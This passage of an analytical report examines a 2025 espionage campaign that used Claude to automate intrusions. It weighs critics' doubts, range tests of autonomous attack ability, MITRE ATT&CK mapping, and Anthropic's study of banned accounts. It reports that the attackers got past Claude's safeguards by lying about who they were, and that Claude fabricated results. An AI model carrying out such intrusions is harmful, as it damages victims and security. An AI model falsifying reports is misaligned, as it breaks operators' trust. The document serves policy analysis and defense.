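Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, CyberScoop reported, but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really accelerated, where the model had hallucinated or how often people had to intervene. She asked for prompts, code samples and examples of failure. Anthropic would have good reason to withhold the prompts, which could help imitators. An attacker would seem to gain less from a count of how often operators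 rejected Claude's recommendations, and outsiders would learn more about autonomy from that count than from the headline percentage.

Beaumont also objected that the attackers' techniques were all off-the-shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Ars Technica reported that many researchers compared the advance to Metasploit and SEToolkit, long-established hacking toolkits that they believed had not made attacks meaningfully more severe. Anthropic accepts the factual part of this criticism. Graham told Congress that the campaign produced no fundamentally new techniques.

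But the age of the tools doesn't show whether a human or an AI was running them. An agent that selects and runs an old scanner without help is as autonomous as one that writes its own. The objection is stronger against claims about uplift, because an organisation that already detects these tools has some protection however fast the attacker works. The attackers' system also had a public precedent. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* points to Hexstrike, a package that lets AI agents operate more than 150 security tools, and adds that such software still needs intensive human involvement and expertise. If the same was true of the attackers' framework, the operators did more than approve the AI's actions.

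Dan Tentler, the founder of the security company Phobos Group, found the account implausible. He asked Ars Technica why models would give attackers what they want "90% of the time" when everyone else gets "ass-kissing, stonewalling, and acid trips". His objection partly misreads Anthropic's figure, which is the share of the work done by the model, not its success rate. The attackers also got fabricated results, which may be what he means by "acid trips". They got around the stonewalling by lying to the model about who they were, which a legitimate tester has less reason to do.

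Others have also gotten models to do this kind of work. CyberScoop notes that researchers at New York University had already built a similar framework, which used a public version of ChatGPT to automate large parts of a ransomware attack. Coates told Congress about a Stanford test on a live network in which an AI agent outperformed nine of ten professional testers, and 82 percent of the flaws it reported were valid. Models have also improved a great deal since 2025, so general doubt about what they can do is a weaker argument now than it was then. Still, none of this shows that this group got as much autonomous work out of Claude as claimed.

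The attackers entered only a handful of about thirty targets, and Ars Technica asked whether they would have done better with more human involvement. Murray suggested that Claude's false reports might explain the low success rate. Perhaps they do, but a low rate can still be a good bargain. On Graham's estimate that one operator did the work of ten people, the same staff working by hand could have attacked about three organisations instead of thirty. Even if they had entered all three, they would only have matched the low end of "a handful". (This ignores the cost of failed attempts, which can alert defenders. In this case the sustained activity led Anthropic to the accounts.)

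The headline figure is also an average over thirty targets, most of them failures, so it may be a poor guide to how autonomously Claude carried out the few intrusions that succeeded, which are the ones that matter for an end-to-end operation. Reconnaissance ran with almost no human input, and most of the attacks may never have got much beyond it. Suppose Claude spent three hours on each of 26 failed targets, with five minutes of human attention per target, and ten hours on each of four successful ones, with four hours of human attention per target. People would then account for 13 percent of the total time, which is within Anthropic's range, but for 29 percent of the time on the attacks that worked. These numbers are invented, and the real split could be much less lopsided.

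The remaining objection is that all the evidence comes from Anthropic, an interested party. Anthropic sells models to defenders, and it used the campaign to argue that defenders need them and that the US should restrict chip exports to China. The researcher Daniel Card called the report "marketing guff". Woodward and Rogoyski accept Anthropic's account of the campaign, but they also describe AI developers' warnings about their own models as partly an attempt to spread fear, uncertainty and doubt while the developers raise enormous sums of money.

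On the other hand, the report is embarrassing for Anthropic, whose safeguards failed for up to two weeks, and the company disclosed facts that weaken its own account, including the fabricated results and the low success rate. It also notified victims and authorities and shared indicators with rival developers, any of whom could have contradicted a false account. It is very unlikely that Anthropic invented the campaign. It could much more easily have overstated a percentage that nobody had defined and nobody outside the company could check.

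### The campaign as a turning point

Those who saw the campaign as a turning point mostly accepted these limits. An IAPS memo called it apparently the first publicly known case of AI systems autonomously carrying out multi-step attacks on well-defended real-world targets. IAPS considered this significant because recent evaluations had found only limited autonomous attack abilities, and researchers had demonstrated multi-stage attacks only on practice networks. The memo also said that the operation's impact was unknown, and that AI had helped the attackers exploit existing gaps such as unpatched systems and default passwords. Default passwords seem inconsistent with a well-defended target, though a large organisation can have strong security overall and one neglected server.

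Just Security's *The Era of AI-Orchestrated Hacking Has Begun* answers the sceptics more directly. It grants that Claude hallucinated and that the tools were unsophisticated, but argues that the operational tempo was new and that no human team could match it. It also argues that the campaign makes commercial sense. Many Chinese state-affiliated hacking groups operate like businesses, breaking into organisations on a large scale and selling what they find, so automation would appeal to them for the same reason it appeals to any other business. The choice of thirty targets and the low success rate fit this account, which also helps explain why a state group would put up with an unreliable and closely monitored tool.

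The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, described the campaign as "the dawn of a new era" for AI agents in cyberattacks but cautioned that it was not entirely autonomous, because human hackers were monitoring the agents' work. In a later IAPS report, Kraprayoon and colleagues similarly write that AI agents have autonomously executed significant portions of state-sponsored campaigns, and they treat systems that can plan and sustain whole operations on their own as a further step.

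The campaign could mark a turning point even if the AI did less of the work than the headline figure suggests. If people still have to do a fraction of the work, and the model's part takes none of their time, the number of targets each operator can handle is multiplied by one divided by that fraction. A human share of 20 percent means five times as many targets, and 10 percent means ten times as many, so going from 80 to 90 percent automation doubles the attackers' reach. If unseen human checking brought the human share to 30 percent, each operator could still handle a little over three times as many targets. That would be a large gain for an intelligence service with a fixed number of skilled staff, even if Anthropic overstated its model's share of the work. It would not make the campaign a full AI operation, because an attack can gain a great deal of speed and scale while still depending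 on people at every stage.

### Outside confirmation

Congress took up the campaign within two weeks of the report, but it relied on Anthropic for the facts. The House Homeland Security Committee's (2025) letter asking the company to testify introduces its account of the operation with "According to Anthropic's November 2025 report". The committee's accompanying press release, *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), uses the label "AI-Assisted, Partially Autonomous", which is more careful than most of the headlines.

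At the December hearing, Graham repeated the main figures under oath. The oath made a false statement riskier, but he was still speaking for Anthropic, and none of the other three witnesses, two technology executives and Coates, claimed to have investigated the campaign. When Representative Dale Strong asked what the Department of Homeland Security and CISA can see of such incidents, Graham said he was not familiar with the specifics.

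The Director of National Intelligence did not mention the espionage campaign in her opening statement when she presented the annual threat assessment to the Senate in March 2026, so the statement offers no confirmation. In *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*, Gabbard (2026) said that AI would increasingly shape cyber operations, and her example was an August 2025 extortion operation against government, health care and emergency services, among others. This is probably the "vibe hacking" case that Anthropic had reported that summer. Little can be inferred from the omission, since an opening statement has room for few examples and intelligence agencies may prefer not to discuss an espionage case in public.

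Later writing can make the evidence look broader than it is. When Woodward and Rogoyski described the campaign in August 2026, they cited Anthropic, the Paul, Weiss memo, IAPS and Just Security. The last three rely on Anthropic's account, so all four citations depend on one investigation. As of late 2026, no victim or government appears to have published independent evidence of how much of the work Claude did.

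Part of the reason may be that nobody has the job of finding out. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2026) observed in February that the US government has no systematic way to tell whether an attack resulted from novel AI capabilities or from conventional methods. An article in Lawfare proposes an independent AI Security Review Board to investigate the role of AI in real incidents, starting with cyberattacks. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated major security failures, and would include full-time members from government, industry and civil society. For this campaign, such a board would need Anthropic's logs to see what the operators asked for and how often they overruled Claude. It would also need the victims' logs to see which of Claude's reported successes were real.

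## Range tests of whether models can finish an attack without operators

Researchers can test how far Claude would have got without its operators only on practice networks, because even complete logs of the campaign could not show this. They give a model a target, let it run without human help and record where it stops. If a model of similar strength finishes the attack alone, the attackers probably chose to have approvals and could have done without them. If it stalls, people or software probably did what the model could not do in the real campaign.

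### How a range test works

A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising or testing attacks. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built one called The Last Ones, which imitates a small company's network. The attack on it has 32 steps, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network, and would take a person about 20 hours, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The steps span four subnets (separate sections of the network), so the model has to find ways to move from one to the next.

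The model starts with access to the network. In the Northgate attack, this would mean starting on the portal server with the second stage already done. The model has an objective and a set of tools, and nobody answers its questions or corrects its mistakes. The attempt ends when the model reaches the last step, which counts as completion, or hits its token limit, which AISI sets at up to 100 million (tokens are the small pieces of text a model reads and writes). AISI also reports the average number of steps completed, which gives some credit to runs that fail late.

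*Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) measures success differently, counting the hidden pieces of text the agent finds on some ranges and the machines it fully controls on others. In eight scenarios, each limited to one hour, the agent found 67 of 164 hidden texts, or 41 percent. It also solved every small and medium-sized network, so its performance can seem mediocre or alarming depending on which figure is reported.

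Ranges test orchestration as well as individual skills. Irregular, a company that tests AI models' hacking abilities, created its *CyScenarioBench* benchmark with the same aim, because models that did well on individual tasks often failed to put them in sequence.

Long attacks also magnify small error rates. Suppose that every step of a 32-step attack has the same chance of working, and that one failure ends the run unless a person repairs it:

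| Chance that each step works | Chance of finishing alone | Chance of finishing if a person can repair one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 3 percent | 16 percent |
| 96 percent | 27 percent | 63 percent |
| 98 percent | 52 percent | 87 percent |
| 99 percent | 72 percent | 96 percent |

Real agents can retry, and some steps are much harder than others, so this is only a rough approximation. But it suggests why completion rates can jump when a model improves slightly, and why ten minutes of human help can matter far more than its share of the total time.

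### Models from autumn 2025

Anthropic does not name the version of Claude that the attackers used, so nobody outside the company can match a range score to the campaign exactly. The dates narrow it down. Anthropic began banning the attackers' accounts in mid-September and released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September, probably too late for them to have used it. In Anthropic's own tests, Sonnet 4.5 was at least as good at hacking tasks as Opus 4.1, which had come out two months earlier. Its scores are therefore probably a slightly generous estimate of what the attackers' model could do alone. (They may also have used several versions, with a cheaper one for routine scans.)

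Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 on nine ranges, one of which reproduced the 2017 breach of the credit-reporting company Equifax. The model completed that attack in two of five trials, using only a command line and standard hacking tools. It recognised a well-known flaw, wrote a working exploit from memory, found login keys on the first machine and used them to reach the databases, all without human approval. The Equifax range had no active defences. On five of the nine ranges, the model made no meaningful progress without a specialised toolkit.

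That was still an advance. *AIs Are Getting Better at Finding and Exploiting Security Vulnerabilities* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Anthropic's conclusion that barriers to "relatively autonomous cyber workflows are rapidly coming down".

Sonnet 4.5 looked less capable in AISI's tests. It attempted The Last Ones 15 times with up to 10 million tokens and five times with up to 100 million, and never finished. It averaged at most 16 of the 32 steps, since Claude Opus 4.6, a later model that AISI ranked second in April 2026, averaged 16. On short, self-contained tasks, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 percent of the time at work that takes an expert 16 minutes, assuming a limit of only 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* similarly found that models in late 2025 completed apprentice-level hacking tasks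 about half the time.

The software around a model could change these results substantially. In June 2025, Anthropic and Carnegie Mellon University published tests of Incalmo, a toolkit that turns a model's general instructions into the specific commands needed to carry them out. Working alone, no model completed an attack on any of the ten networks tested, but with Incalmo, models succeeded at least partly on nine. On the Equifax range, the older Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave up without finding its targets when it worked alone, but with the toolkit it took data from all 48 databases without a person having to step in.

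Incalmo did much of the technical work and left the planning to the model, whereas the attackers' framework seems to have managed the attack while Claude did the technical work. The Incalmo results therefore don't show how well the attackers' framework would have run unattended. Still, given those results, Sonnet 4.5's unaided scores are a poor guide to what a well-equipped group could have done in 2025.

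### The strongest models of 2026

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish The Last Ones, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps across all ten, so the seven failed attempts averaged about 18. A later version of the model finished The Last Ones in six of ten attempts and Cooling Tower, a range built around industrial equipment, in three of ten. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in three of ten attempts.

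TechInformed reports that Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, also finished the attack in one of ten attempts run by British and American government testers. Moonshot later released the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so attackers can run it on their own machines. A model that succeeds once in ten attempts is unreliable, but someone attacking thirty weakly defended companies might accept that rate.

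As late as June, *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of range tests, found the best systems "far from reliable end-to-end attackers". They missed hidden entry points, lost track of long attacks after the first break-in, and did much better on some runs than on others.

That judgement was soon out of date. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported results from its hardest range so far. Zero Energy simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research, with separate Windows networks for corporate, management and research work. Its defences include encrypted or signed internal traffic, a dedicated machine for administrators and software that watches for attacks on individual computers. AISI planted no route through the network, whereas on The Last Ones a route existed for the model to find.

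The models started on a machine with a network connection but no passwords for the Windows systems. They had to obtain the scrambled form of the research network's main administrator password, which would give them control of its Windows machines. AISI gave them only this objective, according to *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026). The models formed hypotheses about the defences, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this behaviour on its earlier ranges.

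*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. Its median time was 15.4 hours, so the five hours in the title presumably refers to an unusually fast run. *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs and that an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth.

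| Range | Model | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Equifax simulation | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 2 of 5 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | None |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first version tested | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Kimi K3 | 1 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 3 of 10 |
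| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

The median successful run cost $429 with GPT-6 Astra and $168 with GPT-6.2 Astra. At these prices, an attacker could afford to let several runs fail before involving a person.

### Missing defenders and other ways ranges are too easy

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and a model is not penalized for setting off alarms. Zero Energy is harder, but it has no security team, human or AI, to respond to what its automated protection detects. AISI also had to turn off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well inside the simulation. The network was small, had no real users and, unlike most companies' networks today, did not use cloud services.

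A configuration mistake in Zero Energy's router also helped the models by letting them make their traffic appear to come from inside the network. They could then reach protected systems without first breaking into the outward-facing machines. In the campaign, operators had to approve the first break-in. Neither range is a good test of whether a model can get in from outside, because The Last Ones skips that step by design and the router mistake let models avoid part of it in Zero Energy.

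Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran an attacking agent against the same networks with and without AI agents defending them. On two of the networks, with 6 and 30 machines, the best defence cut the attacker's score from 100 percent to zero. On a simulated military intelligence network, the attacker went from controlling all 16 machines to controlling none. It still made progress on a company network, but took three times as long and controlled 45 percent fewer machines.

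A weaker defender did not help on that company network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues found that a small model detected the attacker ten times faster than the stronger defender had, but then failed to change the stolen passwords and locked itself out. The attacker took over 11 of 13 machines, as many as with no defence. Most of these researchers work for companies that sell security agents or cyber ranges, so they have an interest in the outcome. Their result is still the most direct evidence here that scores on undefended ranges may not carry over to defended ones.

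*AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, from the American research organisation RAND, also calls for tests with active defenders. RAND saw one model exploit progress that another model had already made on the same target, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues saw agents retrieve published solutions to practice networks. Either could make a model look more capable than it is. Zero Energy is less vulnerable to the second problem because AISI had no intended solution that anyone could publish.

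AISI disabled the safeguards of the models it tested on Zero Energy, whereas the 2025 attackers had to deceive Claude about their objective. An agent that knows the whole objective can plan better than one that doesn't.

How much these differences matter depends on the target. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September 2026, none of which exploited new kinds of weakness. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that models that reached real companies' systems during tests that summer also mostly got in by basic means, such as reusing exposed passwords. Many real organisations are evidently about as easy to enter as a weakly defended test range, though the campaign's targets were probably harder on average.

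### What a well-built attack system could add

Range tests can also make models look weaker than they would be in an attacker's hands, partly because the tests limit tokens. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, based on work with Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. On The Last Ones, Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit of 100 million tokens. Under the much smaller limit on AISI's short tasks, GPT-5.5 did not reliably solve one of the six longest, but it solved that task every time once AISI removed the limit.

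AISI also runs its short tasks with simple software around the model. A framework like the one the 2025 attackers built could keep a model from repeating failed steps or forgetting a password it had found. AISI acknowledges that better software, larger budgets or a person steering the agent could have improved the Zero Energy results.

Attackers can also make many attempts. A model that succeeds three times in ten has an 83 percent chance of at least one success in five independent attempts. Attempts against a real company would not be fully independent, because a failure may alert the defenders and make the next attempt harder. An attacker with many targets can partly avoid this problem by moving on to another one.

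AISI did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, so Zero Energy tests autonomy and provides little evidence about uplift. A model that gets stuck halfway through every run could still save a skilled person most of a week.

### Whether the campaign needed its approval points

The attackers gave approval at three points, before exploitation, the use of stolen passwords and the final choice of data. On the Equifax range, Sonnet 4.5 did the equivalent of the first two steps without human approval. In the campaign, Claude tested at least one exploit before an operator approved it. The attack therefore did not technically require a person's permission, at least when Claude's earlier work was sound.

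The attackers' model often probably could not have finished an attack without operators. Sonnet 4.5 failed most of its Equifax trials and never finished The Last Ones, and the attackers' model was probably no better. An operator who noticed a false result at an approval point, or sent Claude back to try something else, could have kept an attack going that would otherwise have stalled. Some of the successful intrusions may have depended on this checking, even though they did not need the operators' permission.

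But the attackers didn't need to succeed often. Suppose an unsupervised agent had a 10 percent chance of breaking into each of thirty targets. It would enter three on average, which is arguably a handful, and would have a 96 percent chance of entering at least one. The 10 percent is invented, and the true figure against large companies and government agencies could have been much lower. Still, the campaign's results are modest enough that an agent working alone might have achieved some of them.

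The third approval differs from the first two because range tests don't measure whether a model can decide what is worth stealing. The tester chooses the target in advance, and the model only has to get it. The theft could have gone ahead without a person choosing the files, though the spies might have ended up with a lot of public information because Claude mislabelled some of its findings.

Ranges without defenders also can't measure the value of caution. An intelligence service may want to pause even when its agent could continue, but The Last Ones doesn't penalize a model for the noise it makes by pressing on.

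The approval points therefore probably served mainly to give the operators control and let them be cautious, but the operators' checks at those points were probably necessary for some of the successes in 2025. Against a network like Zero Energy, a group using GPT-6.2 Astra with its safeguards disabled could drop the first two approvals and lose little except the chance to call off the attack.

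## What counting attack techniques shows and misses

A range test scores a whole attack, but security teams usually describe a real intrusion as a list of the techniques the attackers used. For the 2025 campaign, the length of that list isn't a good measure of how dangerous the attacker was.

### How ATT&CK describes an attack

The standard vocabulary for these lists is ATT&CK, which MITRE (2026) says is based on real-world observations. A tactic is a goal, such as initial access to a network. A technique is a way of reaching that goal, such as phishing, and a sub-technique is a more specific version, such as phishing with an infected attachment. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2026), the October version for attacks on ordinary company systems has 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques. There were 14 tactics until April 2026, when MITRE split defense evasion into stealth and defense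 impairment.

To map an incident, an analyst picks out each thing the attackers did and assigns it to the technique that fits best. MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign*, the catalogue's entry C0062, does this for the 2025 campaign in 26 rows. Each row has a technique's number, its name and a sentence on how the attackers used it. Five of them look roughly like this:

| What Claude did | Tactic | Technique |
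|---|---|---|
| Scanned a target's systems for weaknesses | Reconnaissance | Active Scanning: Vulnerability Scanning |
| Used a flaw in a public web server to get in | Initial Access | Exploit Public-Facing Application |
| Took login certificates from configuration files | Credential Access | Unsecured Credentials: Credentials In Files |
| Created a hidden account | Persistence | Create Account: Local Account |
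| Searched internal databases for proprietary information | Collection | Data from Information Repositories: Databases |

All 26 rows cite Anthropic's November 2025 report, so the entry restates the company's account and doesn't confirm it.

Mapping an attack to techniques takes judgement. One row covers the dedicated servers on which the attackers ran their tools. MITRE files it under Compromise Infrastructure, a heading for machines that attackers take over from someone else, but says only that the attackers operated the servers. Acquire Infrastructure seems to fit at least as well. The closest the entry comes to recording orchestration is in the same infrastructure row, where MITRE mentions coordinating several tools and preserving the state of the operation between sessions.

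The entry also lists techniques alphabetically rather than in the order they occurred, so the hidden account appears well above the break-in that made it possible. In the machine-readable version, MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign (C0062)*, every technique has a score of 1, including obtaining Claude Code and obtaining a set of free hacking tools. Counting the rows misses human involvement, which appears only in the descriptions. According to one, Claude collected data without human direction, and according to another, the attackers approved a summary before the data left.

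These limits don't make ATT&CK a faulty vocabulary. In the study guide *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, Rees warns students that the catalogue is "not a strict timeline" and that attackers skip and repeat tactics. Defenders mainly use it to decide which behaviours to look for, and for that purpose it often matters little whether a person or a model typed the command.

### The study of 832 banned accounts

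Anthropic used the same catalogue to study how attackers use its models. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) examined 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They left out banned accounts with too little detail to map. For each account they examined, they summarized the activity, extracted the techniques from the summary and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, which had 14 tactics.

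MITRE's entry lists what the attackers did, while the study lists what each account used Claude for. In version A of the Northgate attack, where a skilled attacker works by hand and a model writes one program, MITRE would list techniques from every stage and the study would probably record one or two. The study's figures are therefore close to a count of the component skills the model supplied.

The 832 accounts produced 13,873 observations, an average of 16.7 each, and the median account used Claude for 16 different techniques. These figures are close, so the study probably counted each technique once per account. If so, an account that scanned a thousand networks would get the same count for scanning as an account that scanned one.

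| Use of Claude | Share of accounts |
|---|---|
| Any form of defense evasion | 84.4 percent |
| Writing malware | 67.3 percent |
| Disguising files or code | 64.7 percent |
| Collecting data from a compromised machine | 55.9 percent |
| Disabling or weakening security software | 54.9 percent |
| Lateral movement | 6.5 percent |

Users asked Claude for malware or help hiding it in most accounts, and used it to move through a network in only 54. Part of this gap may be due to when Anthropic ended access, because an account cut off while its owner is still writing malware is never used for lateral movement.

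The mix of techniques shifted somewhat between the first and second halves of the year. Account discovery (finding out which user accounts exist on a network) rose by 8.9 percent and automated data theft by 6.2 percent, while development of malware and other tools fell by 12 percent and phishing by 8.6 percent. Attackers were using Claude less to prepare and more to work inside networks. The median number of techniques was 16 in both halves.

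Anthropic also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100. Up to 35 points reflect the attacker, including how clear their intent is, how skilled they seem and how they try to avoid detection. Up to 35 more reflect what the model could contribute, with more points for coding agents and direct access by other programs because both make attacks easier to automate. The last 30 reflect actual or potential damage.

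The score is the sum of these three parts. An account with 30 points for the attacker, 25 for the model and none for damage gets 55. Multiplying the parts, as traditional risk formulas do, would give zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition because someone who has built working malware deserves attention even if there is no sign they have used it yet. The score therefore measures how worrying a case is and does not predict whether an attack will succeed.

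By this measure, the share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first half of the period to 56 percent in the second. Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain some of the increase. A count of techniques would have missed any real increase, because the median account used no more techniques than before.

### Thirty techniques across 13 tactics

The campaign received the maximum score of 100. Its attackers used 30 techniques, nearly twice the median, across 13 of the 14 tactics. But dozens of medium-risk actors had a comparable profile, and several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques. A threshold of 30 techniques would have flagged the campaign along with many less dangerous users.

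Across all the accounts, the correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, so technique counts accounted for only about 7 percent of the variation in scores. The attackers' skill had a similar correlation with the score, 0.28, after the researchers took skill out of the score. The number of techniques also varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20.

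Counts perform so badly because they rise when someone asks for one more skill, but not when that person connects the skills they already have. Suppose two people use Claude for the same five techniques from the Northgate attack. One asks for a scanning script in March, a password tester in May and the other three over the summer, and never breaks into anything. The other runs version B, in which an agent works through the whole attack and stops for three approvals. Both have a count of five. The count also stays the same when an attacker goes from one target to thirty, which is arguably the main thing the 2025 attackers gained from Claude.

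A technique's name also doesn't show who carried it out. MITRE lists Claude's record-keeping in the campaign under Generate Content. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a MITRE research centre, explains that this technique covers content attackers write themselves or get from third parties, as well as content they produce with AI.

Attackers also tend to reuse techniques that work. Brian Donohue of the security company Red Canary argues in an abstract for MITRE's *ATT&CKcon 6.0*, a conference on the catalogue, that they have relied on the same small set for years. THE Journal's *Studies Suggest AI Is Accelerating Familiar Cyber Attacks* (2026) describes research from that summer in which AI made attacks faster and larger without replacing the known methods. If that is AI's main effect, a list of methods will change little as attackers adopt it.

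The count of 30 is also less reliable than it looks. MITRE's entry for the same campaign has 26 rows, or 22 techniques if sub-techniques aren't counted separately, and they fall under at most ten tactics. MITRE worked from the public report and a newer version of the catalogue, while Anthropic had its own records. Guru and colleagues name three of their 30 techniques: logging in to other machines over SSH (a standard tool for remote access), exploiting flaws in internal services, and packing up stolen data for removal. MITRE's entry includes none of these. MITRE lists no techniques under the lateral movement tactic, even though it states in the entry's opening summary that the attackers used Claude for lateral movement.

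### What set the riskiest attackers apart

That gap is unfortunate because lateral movement was the best single marker of a high-risk account. The 54 accounts that used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole sample. Other hands-on techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the sample overall. They included copying passwords from a machine's operating system and planting web shells, which are small programs that let an attacker control a web server remotely. Which techniques an attacker asks for therefore matters far more than how many.

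Guru and colleagues emphasise how the attackers connected their techniques in the campaign. Within a stage, Claude chose what to probe next without waiting for an operator. Once inside a victim's cloud network, it used login keys and access tokens it found there to move further in. When it encountered systems that nobody had anticipated, such as a process for signing software packages, it changed its approach. It then compressed tens of thousands of stolen records for removal, and a person directed the final download to the attackers' machine.

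In this account, Claude made real decisions within each stage, but it is unclear whether Claude or the attackers' code controlled the order of the stages.

The two explanations aren't fully consistent. Guru and colleagues write that the highest-risk actors stand out by the techniques they ask for, but also that these actors often look ordinary in both the type and the number of their techniques. The campaign used an ordinary number of techniques, but their type was unusual, since fewer than 12 accounts used Claude for remote logins over SSH. A list that gave extra weight to rare, hands-on techniques would probably have ranked the campaign above most other accounts with 30 techniques.

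Extra weight might not have put the campaign at the top, however. Accounts that used Claude for lateral movement scored 10.5 points higher on average than those that did not, while the campaign was 53 points above the mean. The type of technique probably separates a riskier group from everyone else, and orchestration probably helps to separate the campaign from the rest of that group. Anthropic expects the type of technique to become less informative, because ordinary attackers are starting to use AI inside networks.

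About 80 percent of the accounts used Claude Code, and they scored no differently from accounts that used only the chat interface, even though the scoring gives extra points for coding agents. Either those points are few or the Claude Code users scored lower on other factors. Using an agent is different from letting it run an operation, and many of these people presumably used Claude Code to write malware much as a programmer would use it to write any other software.

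### Problems with the study

Guru and colleagues attribute the campaign's score of 100 to its agentic components, but the score combines points for the attacker, the model and the damage, with no separate component for orchestration. A campaign by a state-sponsored group with clear intent, using a coding agent against government and critical infrastructure, would probably have scored close to 100 even if people had directed every step. The score shows that Anthropic considered the campaign extremely dangerous, but the evidence that orchestration made it so comes from the description of a single case.

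The link between lateral movement and high scores may also be partly a result of how the scores are calculated. Guru and colleagues give techniques such as lateral movement and credential theft the highest risk weight, and if those weights feed into an account's score, accounts that use these techniques will automatically score higher. The researchers did test the effect of technical skill, which Claude had graded, by removing it from the score. The top six actors stayed in the same order, and the overall ranking barely changed. The researchers describe no similar test for the choice of techniques.

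It is also unclear how the campaign fits into the sample. The study uses "account" and "actor" almost interchangeably, but Graham told Congress that the attackers had spread their work over many accounts. If the 30 techniques are the group's combined total, the study compares a group of accounts with single accounts, and each of the group's accounts probably used fewer than 30. That would strengthen the case against counting, because each account might have looked unremarkable if techniques were counted per account.

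All the data come from one company, Anthropic, and cover only the attackers it caught. They exclude attackers who avoided detection or ran a downloadable model. They also exclude legitimate penetration testers, whose lists of techniques might be similar. Verizon included some of the results in its 2026 report on data breaches, but Anthropic supplied the analysis, so the report does not independently confirm them.

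These weaknesses barely affect the narrow point about counting, because one very dangerous attack with an unremarkable number of techniques is enough to support it. The broader claim that orchestration distinguishes the most dangerous attackers needs more cases. Later findings may provide some. CircleID's *Cyberattackers Are Using AI Across More of the Kill Chain, Anthropic Reports* describes attackers increasingly using agents to orchestrate their operations, though these findings also come from Anthropic.

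Anthropic wants MITRE to add categories to ATT&CK for behaviour that links several techniques, and the two organisations are discussing it. When the study came out in June 2026, ATT&CK had no entry for an agent that orchestrates an attack. The October version added several techniques involving AI, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hijacks a model by feeding it instructions. The 2025 group instead used a model to attack other people. A technique for orchestration would let investigators record what the group did, but it would raise the group's technique count only from 30 to 31.

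## OpenAI's High and Critical cyber thresholds

A new ATT&CK entry for orchestration would help investigators describe an attack, but it would not require AI companies to do anything. Most such requirements come from the companies' own safety policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for hacking ability, High and Critical, and OpenAI promises extra safeguards for any model that reaches either one. Both thresholds refer to end-to-end attacks, which a count of techniques can't distinguish from a set of separate requests.

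OpenAI adopted this wording in April 2025, five months before Anthropic detected the campaign. A model can reach each threshold by either of two routes, one through whole attacks and the other through flaws in software:

| | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| General condition | The model "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations" | None |
| Whole attacks | It automates "end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" | It can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks" on hardened targets, "given only a high level desired goal" |
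| Software flaws | It automates "the discovery and exploitation of operationally relevant vulnerabilities" | It can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels" for many hardened critical systems "without human intervention" |
| What OpenAI must do | Protect the model from theft, and have safeguards against misuse before release and against misaligned behaviour before large-scale internal use | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security controls that meet a Critical standard |

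(A zero-day exploit is a working attack on a flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about.)

Both thresholds depend on what a model can do. OpenAI judges this by testing a version of the model that rarely refuses, with the best available scaffolding, so software like the attackers' framework counts in principle. A real attack is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to reach either threshold. OpenAI chose not to give the cyber thresholds a criterion based on real-world results. The same document has one for AI research, a "lagging indicator" under which a model reaches Critical if it has actually sped up progress fivefold for several months.

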